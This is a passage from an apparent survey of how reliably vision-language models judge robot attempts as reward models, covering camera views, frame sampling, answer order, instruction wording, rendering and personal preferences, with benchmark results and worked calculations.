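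Depth is hard to judge from one camera. In a FailBench clip, one view seemed to show grapes between the gripper's jaws, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and output "success", so it had the evidence it needed but did not combine it correctly.

Part of the cause may be how the models encode images. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* compared image encoders for models that predict robot video. With encoders that capture the meaning of a scene, the predicted videos showed the right overall task but tended to lose details of geometry and contact, for example by showing a drawer that had not opened far enough. Many VLMs use encoders of this kind. The study tested video prediction rather than success verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence.

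Objects can also be hidden from the camera. Liang and colleagues found that more than a third of single camera views in their benchmark gave only partial or insufficient evidence. They scored models on the same moments from good and poor views, using Macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising gains and losses of progress. With the poor views, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 0.62 to 0.56 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 0.56 to 0.49. All five specialised models that could take several cameras as separate inputs did better with a poor main view and two extra cameras than with a good view alone.

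### Force and speed

A firm grip and a weak one can look the same on video. In the failed grasps that Pathak and Krishna studied, force readings identified the cause far better than images did. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the detectors received neither, so the benchmark does not show how much those signals would help.

Fast events can fall between frames. FailBench gave 32 evenly spaced frames to models that could not take video. In a one-minute clip, those frames are almost two seconds apart, so the model would usually miss a half-second slip. When *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare attempts, some gave speed as a reason for their choice, but neither benchmark tests whether a VLM can judge speed.

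### Newer models

RoboGrade, published in November 2026, tests newer models on 2,301 attempts from 23 sources, ten of which FailBench also used. The models had to judge whether each attempt succeeded, whether the harm was none, minor or severe, and whether the number of retries was 0, 1–2, or 3 or more. Guessing gives 50% balanced accuracy on success and 33% on harm and retries.

| Model | Success | Harm | Retries |
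|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 57% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87% | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 42% | 42% |

Gemma scored almost the same on FailBench, which suggests that the two benchmarks' success questions are about equally hard. If so, FailBench's best result of 0.77 understates what late-2026 models can do. The comparison is rough, because RoboGrade also gives models a checklist of steps. The researchers left out OpenAI's models because GPT-6.1 Sol had drafted the reference labels, half of which people then reviewed.

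Harm and retries remain hard for models to recognise. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on over 93% of clips without harm or retries, but on only about 34% of those with severe harm or at least three retries. The scoring is strict, since a model must also give the time of each event to within about three seconds. Even so, a teacher that misses most cases of severe harm could reward a robot for finishing a task even if it causes severe harm in the process.

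Newer models judge assembly more accurately on some datasets than on others. On REASSEMBLE, every model's overall quality scores were off by an average of more than one point out of five. On REBOOT, another precision assembly dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 was off by only 0.05. Part of this difference may be due to how much the true scores vary within each dataset.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 only four frames per attempt. The models' balanced accuracy was 92% to 93% on one type of low-cost arm, but 74% to 79% on recordings from a range of other laboratories and robots. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared robots that corrected an error with robots that tried and failed to do so, and found that even models that estimated progress well struggled to recognise a successful recovery.

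### Missing sensors or missed evidence?

Missing sensors could explain these results too. Tian and colleagues respond that people manage without force or touch, which is only partly right, because people also miss things in videos. A person who labelled 200 community videos for Chen found the outcome unclear in 65 of them. On the other 135, the three general models agreed with the person 93% to 94% of the time. In RoboGrade, two people comparing the same pairs of videos agreed on 88% of them, and a later review found that they had sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events.

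FailBench's labels cannot show whether the errors come mainly from the cameras or the models, because many of the labels, like RoboArena's, came from people beside the robot. Missing sensors may well explain some of the assembly errors, but they do not explain the errors with the apple or the grapes, which were clearly visible in the frames the model received. A direct test would be to have people judge the REASSEMBLE clips from the same silent video. If they also scored about 0.60, the cameras would be the main problem, whereas a score near 0.95 would suggest that the models are.

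## Verdicts that change with order, wording and answer format

A model can also give contradictory verdicts on a single pair of recordings, depending on how a program puts the question. It may choose the first of two attempts with the cup, then choose the other when the program shows them in reverse order. Tests for this need no human labels, because a contradiction is a fault whichever attempt a person would choose.

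### Reversing the order of two attempts

*R2S-Eval* ran this test on video pairs from its calibrated simulator. Eight open VLMs from 2025 compared each pair twice, with A and B swapped the second time. On average, they preferred the same video both times in 91.5% of cases. When two videos were nearly tied, the models leaned slightly towards the one presented as A.

The researchers reversed only the order of the VLMs' written descriptions of the videos and kept the descriptions themselves the same. The VLMs also ran with randomness switched off, so the reversal almost certainly caused the changes in verdict. A model given both videos in one query could be more or less sensitive to order.

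On the other 8.5% of pairs, the verdict depended on the order. If a program picks the order at random, such a verdict matches a person's choice half the time, so these pairs add about 4 percentage points of disagreement with people. The same VLMs disagreed with the human majority on about 9% of calibrated pairs. If order mattered as often on the pairs that people judged, it would explain nearly half of those disagreements.

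The rate is similar for some models that judge other kinds of video. The reward model in *AesRM* (2026), which judges the aesthetic quality of videos, changed its preference with the order of the videos on fewer than 20% of pairs, and on about 10% in one benchmark.

### What random order repairs

Suppose the 8.5% of order-dependent verdicts all go to the first video, and two policies are equally good. A policy that always comes first wins half of the remaining pairs plus all of the order-dependent ones:

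0.915 × 0.50 + 0.085 = 54.3%

With random order, it wins half of the order-dependent pairs, and its total falls to 50%. A policy that wins 60% of the other pairs would win 59.2% overall, so the better policy still ranks first. For this reason, *R2S-Eval* randomized and balanced the order, with up to 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies.

Randomizing the order of the videos helps less when the labels are used to train a robot, because the robot learns from individual labels. About 4 labels in 100 would still favour the worse video, and nothing would mark them as unreliable. One of B-Pref's flawed teachers makes more errors than this, with 10% of its answers wrong, and errors on near-ties reverse only small differences in reward. A fixed order would be worse, because if a program always put the newer attempt second, a bias towards the first video would repeatedly reward the robot's older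 behaviour.

### Asking twice and discarding contradictions

Tu and colleagues used a double check to clean up individual labels in RL-SaLLM-F, their method for learning from text descriptions of rollouts:

1. The program gives GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, two rollouts as lists of positions and asks which is better.
2. It asks again with the rollouts in reverse order.
3. If both answers favour the same rollout, the program keeps the label.
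4. If the answers contradict each other, it discards the pair.

The check raised agreement with the scripted teacher from 58.2% to 64.8%. The robot performed better but still did not complete the task, so Tu and colleagues added the imagined rollouts described earlier.

These two figures give a rough idea of how many pairs the check discards. When two answers contradict each other, one matches the script and the other does not, so a single answer to such a pair is right half the time. If k is the share of pairs that the program keeps, then

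58.2% = k × 64.8% + (1 − k) × 50%

and k is about 55%. Out of 100 pairs, asking once gives 58 right labels and 42 wrong ones. The double check discards about 45 of these labels, half of them right, and leaves 36 right and 19 wrong. Each remaining label costs between three and four queries. The estimate is only approximate because the two figures come from separate training runs, and the robot behaved better in the second.

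More than a third of the remaining labels are still wrong by the script's standard. A model that misjudges a pair the same way in both orders passes the check.

The discarded pairs are probably mostly close ones, and a reward model may need some of those. The model soon learns that a cup on the plate is better than a cup on the floor. Once it gives the right choice a probability of 95%, the training penalty is only 0.05, so another such label teaches it little. For a pair that compares a cup in the middle of the plate with a cup on the rim, the probability might be 60% and the penalty 0.51. If the program discards all such pairs, the reward may stay flat where the robot has to finish the task.

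Keeping a contradictory label would not solve this, because the label is no better than chance. The pair is useful only if a better judge labels it, so a contradiction could be used as a signal to ask a person for the label.

Tu and colleagues also tried keeping these pairs as ties. With a tie, the training penalty becomes

penalty = −½ · ln P − ½ · ln(1 − P)

where P is the reward model's probability for one of the rollouts. The penalty is lowest at P = 0.5, so a tie label pushes the two total rewards together. Discarding the pairs worked better. The likely reason is that a contradiction shows only that GPT-4o-mini could not rank the rollouts, and one of them may still have been clearly closer to the goal.

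### Voting over several answers

A vote over repeated judgments can recover a label from some pairs that the double check would discard. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) tests models that choose the better of two written answers about a video. Each model judges each pair eight times, with the order of the answers randomly swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the right answer more often than the wrong one.

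Even so, a vote can be right by luck. Suppose a model always picks whichever answer comes first. If the program randomizes the order for each of the eight votes, the right answer comes first at least five times in 36% of cases, and the model is credited with choosing it. Showing each order exactly four times would always produce a 4–4 tie.

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* measures the remaining bias as the gap between how often a model picks the first answer and how often it picks the second. If a model picks whichever item comes first on 10% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 10%, the gap is zero even though order decides 20% of its verdicts. The gap is suitable for ranking policies, but the share of verdicts that change with order, which *AesRM* reports, is more useful for training labels.

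### Rewording the instruction

Order can't bias a model that scores one attempt at a time, but its scores still depend on the wording of the instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether VLMs score an attempt the same way when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Their benchmark has 2,390 real-robot rollouts with known progress and 21,673 checked paraphrases, or about nine per rollout.

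Paraphrases can change the words, the sentence structure, or the way the action and the goal are phrased. For example, "put the cup on the plate" might become "set the cup down on the plate" or "the cup should end up on the plate".

Jeung and colleagues found that a paraphrase alone could substantially change a progress score, and could change a verdict from failure to success. This sensitivity was widespread and severe in both proprietary and open models, and it grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

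Wording can also matter a lot. In the instruction search by Gumbsch and colleagues, one new instruction removed every false positive on the can-moving task. However, the new instructions often added conditions for success, so they were not pure paraphrases.

In training, a bad choice of wording can cause more persistent errors than a bad choice of order. A program can shuffle the order for every query, but it usually sends the same instruction thousands of times. If the wording adds 10 points to every attempt's score, a robot that learns from comparisons between scores is unaffected. But if the wording leads the model to count a cup that only touches the plate as a success, the mistake recurs in every query. Averaging over several paraphrases would help if their errors differed, but it would require several times as many queries.

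Training can also reduce the effect. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models for text and found that rewording their inputs made them much less accurate. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved that drop in accuracy on one subset.

### Why specialist models are steadier

Reward models trained on robot data were much more stable in the tests by Jeung and colleagues. This may be because training these models ties each score to what happened in a recording, which encourages reliance on the video. Exposure to varied wording may also help, since a model such as Robometer has seen recordings from many laboratories, whose staff describe similar tasks differently. However, these models also differ from general VLMs in other ways that could explain the result.

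Stable scores across paraphrases are valuable only if the scores still depend on the instruction. A model whose scores didn't depend on it would give every paraphrase the same score and pass the test. Liang and colleagues checked for a similar problem by narrowing the task. If the instruction is to put two cups on a plate and the robot has placed only the red one, the narrower instruction "put the red cup on the plate" should get a higher score than the full one.

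In November 2026 tests, general VLMs usually gave more credit to the completed narrower task when they scored whole videos. The Robo-Dopamine models and two other specialist evaluators, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, did so in fewer than half the cases. Some specialists' scores may therefore be steady partly because they depend too little on the wording.

RoboReward's coarse scale can have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues found that the model's output stayed the same on about three-quarters of the steps where the true progress changed. A fair test of wording would therefore include paraphrases, which should not change the score, and small changes of meaning, which should.

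### Scores that contradict comparisons

A vision-language model can score two attempts separately or choose the better one. The two judgments should agree, but *TrustRoboReward*, from August 2026, found that GPT-5 mini gave the winner of the comparison the lower score in 20.15% of the training pairs with both kinds of label. The data covered robot attempts and written answers to questions about robot videos. A reward model that learns from both kinds of label gets conflicting training signals from these pairs.

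The researchers trusted the comparisons and changed the scores, because comparisons had agreed better with people. Their worked example has four items with scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3. According to the comparisons, item 2 is worse than item 4, item 4 is worse than item 1, and item 1 is worse than item 3. The correction works as follows:

1. The program arranges the items from worst to best according to the comparisons: 2, 4, 1, 3.
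2. It writes their scores in that order: 1, 3, 2, 5. The scores should never fall along this line, but they drop from 3 to 2.
3. It replaces the two offending scores with their average, which gives 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5. This is the smallest change that removes the drop, measured by the sum of squared changes.
4. It rounds halves up, which gives 1, 3, 3, 5.

In the original numbering, the correction changes the scores from (2, 1, 5, 3) to (3, 1, 5, 3). Items 1 and 4 are now tied, so the scores no longer contradict the comparison, but they still don't rank item 1 above item 4 as the comparison did.

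This procedure eliminates every reversed pair in the training data. TrustJudge, which averages a model's uncertain scores, still left conflicts in 20.46% of pairs because it does not use the comparisons to correct the scores. The procedure requires that the comparisons not run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Fewer than 1% of groups contained such a circle, and experts relabelled those.

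The averaging step cannot increase the total squared error of the scores if the comparisons are right, but it can make accurate scores less accurate if GPT-5 mini got a comparison wrong.

The researchers then tested how often each trained model's scores and comparisons agreed on new examples.

| Model | Training | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No further training | 62.2% |
| RoboReward-4B | RoboReward's scores | 57.3% |
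| Qwen3-VL-4B | Scores and comparisons, uncorrected | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Scores and comparisons, corrected | 71.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Teacher of the two models above | 68.1% |

Consistent training labels therefore did not produce a fully consistent model. Part of the gain came from an extra stage of reinforcement learning on the corrected scores; without that stage, consistency was 67.1%. Accuracy on comparisons of robot attempts rose much less than consistency, from 82.4% with uncorrected labels to 83.2% with corrected ones.

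Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Applying TrustJudge to the corrected model's answers raised accuracy on comparisons of robot attempts to 85.3% but lowered consistency to 68.8%.

### Two moments or the whole video

Question format still makes a large difference with models from late 2026. Liang and colleagues asked seven general VLMs about the same robot videos in two formats. In the pair format, the model received two neighbouring moments and had to answer +1 for progress or −1 for a setback, with no option for "unchanged". In the sequence format, it received the whole video at one frame per second and scored every frame from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the models. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to rises and falls in progress.

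| Model | Format | Real falls detected | Reported falls that were real | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Pair | 36% | 33% | 0.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence | 24% | 74% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pair | 33% | 26% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 24% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pair | 38% | 29% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sequence | 20% | 69% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Pair | 21% | 20% | 0.56 |
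| GPT-5.6 Terra | Sequence | 13% | 68% | 0.39 |

All seven VLMs detected more falls in the pair format than in the sequence format, but they also raised more false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest Macro-F1 with pairs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did with sequences.

The two formats would cause different problems in robot training. With pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol reported a setback on 8% of the steps where the robot made progress, so the robot would lose reward for good moves. With sequences, it did so on only about 1% of those steps, but its score stayed flat on roughly 39% of them, so the robot would get no reward for that progress (calculated from the published precision and recall).

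The answer options and the number of frames changed together, so the experiment does not show which caused the difference. Liang and colleagues suggest combining the formats, for example by asking about two neighbouring moments while showing the rest of the video.

### Labels and layout

Few published studies test other ways to present robot videos. *R2S-Eval* swapped the order of the descriptions and their letter labels together, so its models may have favoured either the first description or the letter A. Presenting B before A would separate the two explanations.

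The evidence on layout is just as thin. When Liang and colleagues combined several camera views into one picture for Flora-Rewarder, a specialist model, its Macro-F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.52, while models that received each view as a separate image improved. Because the comparison was between different models, layout may not explain the difference. A cleaner test would show one model the same two attempts side by side in a single video, then one after the other, and count how many verdicts change.

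## Verdicts that change with camera, frame sampling and rendering

A model can also score the same robot attempt differently when the question stays the same and only the recording changes. The score can depend on where the camera is placed, which frames are kept from the video, and whether a simulator renders the scene in realistic or crude colours.

### When one view hides the result

Each pixel records light arriving along one straight line, so a single image does not directly show how far along that line an object is. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cube resting on top of another, which can look much like a cube standing behind the other.

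With only a front camera, a vision-language model might reward a robot for placing a cube behind another instead of on top of it. Suppose the camera is 50 centimetres above the table and 1 metre from a stack of two 5-centimetre cubes. If the upper cube were instead on the table about 12 centimetres behind the lower one, its top edge would appear at the same height in the picture. It would look only about a tenth smaller, and the front cube would hide its base. A side camera would show the gap.

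Tu, Tan and colleagues tested Robometer, the reward model trained partly on comparisons, on four simulated tasks. The simulator filmed the attempts from 17 test cameras and supplied the true progress. They also fine-tuned a separate copy for each task on video from cameras within a limited range of angles. The "far" test cameras were outside that range. The table gives the mean absolute error in estimated progress, on a scale from 0 to 1.

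| Task | Original, one view (range over camera groups) | Fine-tuned, one familiar view | Fine-tuned, one far view | Fine-tuned, far and fixed views averaged | Far and fixed views judged jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 0.23–0.26 | 0.074 | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Insert a peg | 0.15–0.17 | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| Stack a cube | 0.28–0.30 | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
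| Pick up a cube | 0.19–0.22 | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |

The original Robometer's average error was high in every camera group and varied little between them. Fine-tuning reduced the error on every task, but on two tasks it also made accuracy depend on the camera angle. The error on pushing a cube more than doubled at far angles. A laboratory that fine-tunes a reward model and then moves its camera could lose much of the benefit without noticing.

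Adding a second camera helped most when the model judged both views together. In the last column, the model receives both pictures from each moment, along with each camera's position and direction, and gives one score. Averaging two separate scores is cruder because it gives a camera with a blocked view as much weight as one that shows the stack clearly. On the stacking task, averaging did not reduce the error, whereas judging the views together cut it by about two-thirds.

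Averaging scores across cameras can give worse results than using one good camera. In a small test of the original Robometer on picking up a cube, the best camera's scores had a correlation of 0.79. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores lowered the correlation to 0.43, and averaging the scores from all five cameras gave 0.50.

Most of the gain from judging the pictures together came from combining them inside the model rather than from knowing where the cameras were. On picking up a cube, averaging separate scores gave an average error of 0.106. Joint judgment lowered it to 0.039 without the camera positions and 0.035 with them.

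The gain was smaller on a real robot arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Across three tasks, the average error was 0.081 with joint judgment and 0.103 with averaging. These recordings contained no failed attempts, and the progress labels came from elapsed time. Each result comes from one training run, and Tu, Tan and colleagues did not train a robot on the scores.

Adding a camera view does not always improve verdicts. *I-FailSense* (2025) trained a detector to recognise when a robot had done something other than its instructed task. The detector was right 90% of the time with an outside camera alone and 88% of the time with an added view from the robot.

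### When the angle changes but nothing is hidden

Changing the camera angle can make a model's scores less reliable even if every important object stays in view. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) rotated the camera by 30° in eight simulated tasks while keeping the gripper and objects visible. They measured how closely each model's scores followed the order of events in successful attempts. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.65 for ReWiND, the 2025 progress model, and from 0.97 to 0.88 for their own method, FLORA. FLORA uses a program to calculate progress from the 3D positions of points tracked on the gripper and objects, so it depends less on how the scene looks.

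The researchers then moved the camera by nearly 45° on a real arm learning to open a box. They kept the old reward models and trained new policies for 30 minutes. The robot opened the box in 2 of 20 attempts with ReWiND and 15 of 20 with FLORA. From the original angle, ReWiND had produced 8 successes in 20 attempts after 20 minutes of training and 20 in 20 after 40 minutes. The new angle appears to have slowed learning, although the researchers tested only one task.

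One possible cause is the way models encode images. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted CLIP's vectors for images of five simulated tasks, each filmed from three angles. The vectors clustered by camera angle rather than by task. After the researchers fine-tuned the encoder on 500 images from several angles, the vectors clustered by task. CLIP is much older than current VLMs, so this does not show how strongly newer encoders respond to camera angle.

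Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such effects in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. Their method, DiTaR, first trains a network to capture details of a video that the instruction does not explain, such as the background. A second network captures the changes that matter to the task, and a third predicts how those changes should continue. The reward is

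r_t = exp(−e_t) − exp(−e_{t−4})

where e_t is the prediction error at step t. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over four steps, the reward is 0.74 − 0.61, or 0.13. The robot earns a positive reward when its behaviour starts to match the expected course of the task more closely.

Filming the same simulated attempts with a second camera changed ReWiND's reward by 18.5% and DiTaR's by 3.2%. Turning the camera by 4° changed ReWiND's reward 3.8 times as much as DiTaR's, and turning it by 24° changed it 10.7 times as much.

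As with rewording, a new camera that shifts every attempt's reward equally leaves comparisons between attempts unchanged. Comparisons become unreliable when the camera changes some attempts' rewards more than others, or when different cameras film different attempts. Li and colleagues did not report how many preferences the second camera reversed.

### Final frame, spaced frames or full video

A final frame leaves out what happened on the way, and evenly spaced frames can still miss short events. If the frames are s seconds apart and an event lasts d seconds, the chance that at least one frame catches it is

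chance = d / s, up to a maximum of 1

The table applies this to an invented 40-second attempt with the cup. At a random point, the robot either drops the cup and picks it up again, which takes 3 seconds, or bumps the plate for 0.2 seconds.

| Frames sent to the model | Gap between frames | Chance of showing the drop | Chance of showing the bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final frame only | – | 0% | 0% |
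| 4 | 13.3 s | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 4.4 s | 68% | 5% |
| 32 | 1.3 s | 100% | 16% |
| 5 per second | 0.2 s | 100% | 100% |

Four frames could show an empty gripper, the cup in the gripper, the cup near the plate and the cup on the plate. The attempt would look perfect even if a bump occurred between frames. A verdict that the robot succeeded would still be right, but a judgment of how carefully it worked would be wrong, and so would a progress curve that rose throughout. A bump with lasting consequences is easier to catch. If it broke the plate, every later frame could show the pieces.

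Sampling a fixed number of frames can also make a slower robot seem to make fewer brief mistakes, because its frames are further apart. Ten frames are 2.2 seconds apart in a 20-second attempt and 6.7 seconds apart in a 60-second one, so a drop lasting 2 seconds would show up in the frames from 90% of the short attempts but only 30% of the long ones.

Chen's October 2026 study introduced RoboJev, a success detector that normally receives ten frames and the last picture from any extra cameras. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, RoboJev ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% when it received only the final frame.

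Going from four frames to ten made less difference. RoboJev's general-purpose base model scored 88.0% with four frames and 90.0% with ten, but the prompt wording changed too. On 80 attempts at two tasks absent from RoboJev's robot training, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 96.3% with four frames, compared with 92.5% for RoboJev with ten. A stronger model can do better with fewer frames when the outcome is visible at the end. These tests provide little evidence about how well the models detect brief accidents, because the labels record only whether the task succeeded.

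A model that accepts a video file may still skip most of the frames, so full video avoids the problem only if the model processes enough of it. Differences in input can also distort comparisons between models. Navasardyan and colleagues gave whole clips to only some of FailBench's detectors, so part of the difference in scores may come from the input rather than the detectors' ability.

The verdict also depends on how scores from different parts of a video are combined. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sampled one frame per second from 30-second videos, scored each half separately and kept the higher score. It skipped the second half if the robot had succeeded in the first. A robot that put the cup on the plate in the first half and knocked it off in the second would therefore keep full marks, much as it would under RoboArena's furthest-point rule.

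Changing the speed of a recording can also change the reward. When Li and colleagues duplicated frames in real videos of successful attempts, DiTaR's reward fell by 26%. A lower reward makes sense if the robot has actually paused, but a higher frame rate also makes neighbouring frames more alike, so a reward model like this needs frames at a consistent interval. Li and colleagues partly allowed for this in training by adjusting how many frames they skipped in each dataset.

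### Simulated, generated and real pictures

How a simulator looks can determine whether a robot learns at all. Rocamonde and colleagues tested this on the simulated humanoid that learned to kneel, using CLIP as the source of reward. They made the colours of the robot and background more realistic, then replaced a camera that followed the robot with a fixed one pointing slightly down.

| Camera | Colours and textures | Success at kneeling |
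|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Original | More realistic | 91% |
| Fixed | More realistic | 100% |

The robot's body and the sentence describing the goal were the same throughout, so the first two rows are good evidence that rendering alone can matter. The experiment did not test the new camera with the old colours, so it's unclear how much the camera would have helped by itself. In another test, a simulated car never learned to climb a hill with the benchmark's plain drawing, but once the hill and car had realistic textures, it succeeded every time under most of the method's settings.

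The researchers attribute this to CLIP having learned mainly from ordinary pictures, so that it interprets abstract ones poorly. Newer VLMs have probably seen many more simulated robots, so the effect may be smaller today. Still, a teacher that fails in a crude simulator might work in a real kitchen, or vice versa.

Li and colleagues made the same kinds of change to simulated and real videos of successful attempts. The table shows how much the average reward changed.

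| Change to the video | Reward model | Simulated video | Real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | DiTaR | 24% | 4% |
| Camera moved | ReWiND | 60% | 61% |
| Camera turned 8° | DiTaR | 28% | 4% |
| Camera turned 8° | ReWiND | 55% | 30% |
| Strong change of lighting | DiTaR | 19% | 2% |
| Strong change of lighting | ReWiND | 30% | 10% |

Rewards were mostly steadier on real video than on simulated video. This may be because 95% of DiTaR's training data came from real robots, but the simulated and real videos also showed different tasks. In simulation, turning the camera by 8° changed DiTaR's reward by more than the 22% it lost when the researchers shuffled nearby frames.

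In video generated by a world model, objects can also vanish or change shape for reasons unrelated to the robot's actions. Jeon and colleagues used a world model to generate videos of eight policies acting from real starting scenes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, received two fixed views and one wrist view, and scored each video from 0 to 5. The wrist view had the most visual errors, so they prompted GPT-4o to use it only to detect them and to judge the task from the fixed views.

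With this rule, the policy ranking had a rank correlation of 0.970 with the ranking from real tests on RoboArena. When the prompt let all three views count towards success, the correlation fell to 0.862. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of eight lowers the correlation by only 0.024, so the drop reflects more than a single swap between closely matched policies. With so few policies, however, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

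Jeon and colleagues conclude that visual errors in the wrist view misled GPT-4o. Wrist cameras also move quickly and show only part of the scene, which could cause errors on real video too. But in the real-robot test in *AnyviewMeter*, the fine-tuned Robometer had nearly the same error from the wrist camera (0.107) as from the fixed one (0.104). This makes fast movement and a partial view a less likely explanation, at least for a model trained on wrist views.

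### Recording settings to fix and report

Researchers comparing two policies should film both with the same cameras, lenses, camera positions and lighting. They should sample frames at the same time interval, even if longer attempts then require more frames. With any agreement rate or error they publish, they should report these details, the image resolution, how they combined camera views, and whether the video was real, simulated or generated. They should also report any differences in the inputs given to the models being tested.

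Fixed settings make a comparison fair but do not correct a bad view. A front view that makes "on" hard to tell from "behind" will do so for both policies. Letting the model decline to answer when the view is inadequate helps. ProgressLM, a progress model described by Liang and colleagues, can report that a question is unanswerable.

A small test can show how much the camera and frame sampling affect a model's preferences. The experimenter could have the model judge 100 pairs of attempts again from another camera, then with frames taken halfway between the original ones, and report the share of preferences that reverse. Judging the same pairs again with nothing changed gives a baseline, since some models' answers vary at random.

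## Personal preferences and styles of movement

People want the same job done in different ways, so a vision-language model could perceive everything in a video, judge it consistently, and still be a poor teacher for a particular household. One person wants a cup delivered quickly, while another wants the arm to move slowly and keep its distance. The model therefore has to judge both whether the robot did the task and whether it did it the way the person likes, which includes preferences such as speed, distance, gentleness, the order of steps and where objects go.

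In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored task success and preference satisfaction separately on simulated tasks. They tested π0.5, a 2025 policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, without training it on preferences. It completed 97.5% of tasks with a preference about motion, such as staying away from a certain object, and all tasks with a preference about technique, such as holding a mug by its handle. A teacher that judged only success would have given it almost full marks, but its scores for satisfying the preferences were only 24.4% and 25%. Each attempt could earn 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for preference satisfaction, and both scores are a quarter of the corresponding success rate, which suggests that nearly every completed attempt earned 1/4.

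### The limit on one label for everyone

Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer rollout A and 40 prefer rollout B. A teacher that gives everyone the same label matches 60 people if it picks A and 40 if it picks B. If p is the share of people who prefer A, then

best possible match = the larger of p and 1 − p

A sharper camera, a larger model or more training on robot data does not change p, so none of them raises the limit. The limit over many pairs is the average of their individual limits. If people split 95–5 on one pair, 60–40 on another and 50–50 on a third, no single set of labels can match more than about 68% of their choices. Tests against majority labels hide this limit because majority voting discards the minority's answers.

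Information about the person can raise the limit. Suppose half of the 100 people have small kitchens, and 90% of that half prefer A, compared with 30% of the other half. Overall, 60% still prefer A. A teacher given the kitchen size can choose A for the first group and B for the second, which matches 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80% of people.

This works only if the disagreement is stable. A 60–40 split could also arise because everyone finds the two rollouts nearly equal and picks A 60% of the time, in which case knowing who is answering would not help. Pooled labels look the same in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A the same small advantage of 0.41. A policy trained to maximise that reward would choose A every time, even in the homes of the 40 people who consistently dislike it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to record who gave each label and ask some people the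 same question again.

### Replacing "better" with several questions

People disagree much less when the question is more specific. Those who disagree about which attempt was better overall may still agree about which was faster and which was gentler. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets annotators name the qualities that matter, such as speed, carefulness or the formality of a table setting, and compare two attempts on each one. A single reward model takes the video and the name of a quality and returns a score for that quality.

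A simple way to use such scores is to weight them for each person. In an invented example, movement A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for gentleness, and movement B scores 0.5 for speed and 0.8 for gentleness.

| Person's weights | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0.7, gentleness 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.59 | A |
| Speed 0.3, gentleness 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.71 | B |

Two people with different preferences can use the same scores, so only the weights have to be personal. But a weighted sum of those scores misses preferences that depend on each other. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a fast, silent robot because it could startle them.

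Torne and colleagues kept the scores separate and trained the policy to respond to each one, so a user can change the robot's behaviour without retraining. Across four real and two simulated tasks, their method beat methods that used success signals or overall preferences by 38 percentage points. In the starting data for one simulated task, the robot worked quickly on the left and slowly on the right, and the policy learned to work quickly on the right. People supplied the labels, so these results do not show that a general VLM could.

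### Matching a path to a stated wish

The March 2026 path-choosing study by Wu and colleagues covers cases where the user has already stated a preference, such as staying away from a lamp or moving in a zigzag. With the coloured dots in one picture, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 71.4% of the room problems correctly, while the screenshots worked much less well. Having the VLM describe the scene first did not improve accuracy, and giving each path its own picture and score lowered it, probably because the VLM's scoring scale varied between pictures. GPT-4o did worse on the room problems but was the best model on the shape of arm movements, at 69.5%. Fine-tuning on 98 examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy to 75%, although the test had only 28 problems.

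These figures measure whether a VLM can identify the path that fits a description, not whether the person who asked for a "curved" path would have liked the one it chose.

### Recognising a style in a demonstration

Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, trained a model to recognise how a robot had done a task. They wanted a robot to follow requests such as "grasp low" on a new task without anyone labelling the new demonstrations. The October 2026 method works as follows:

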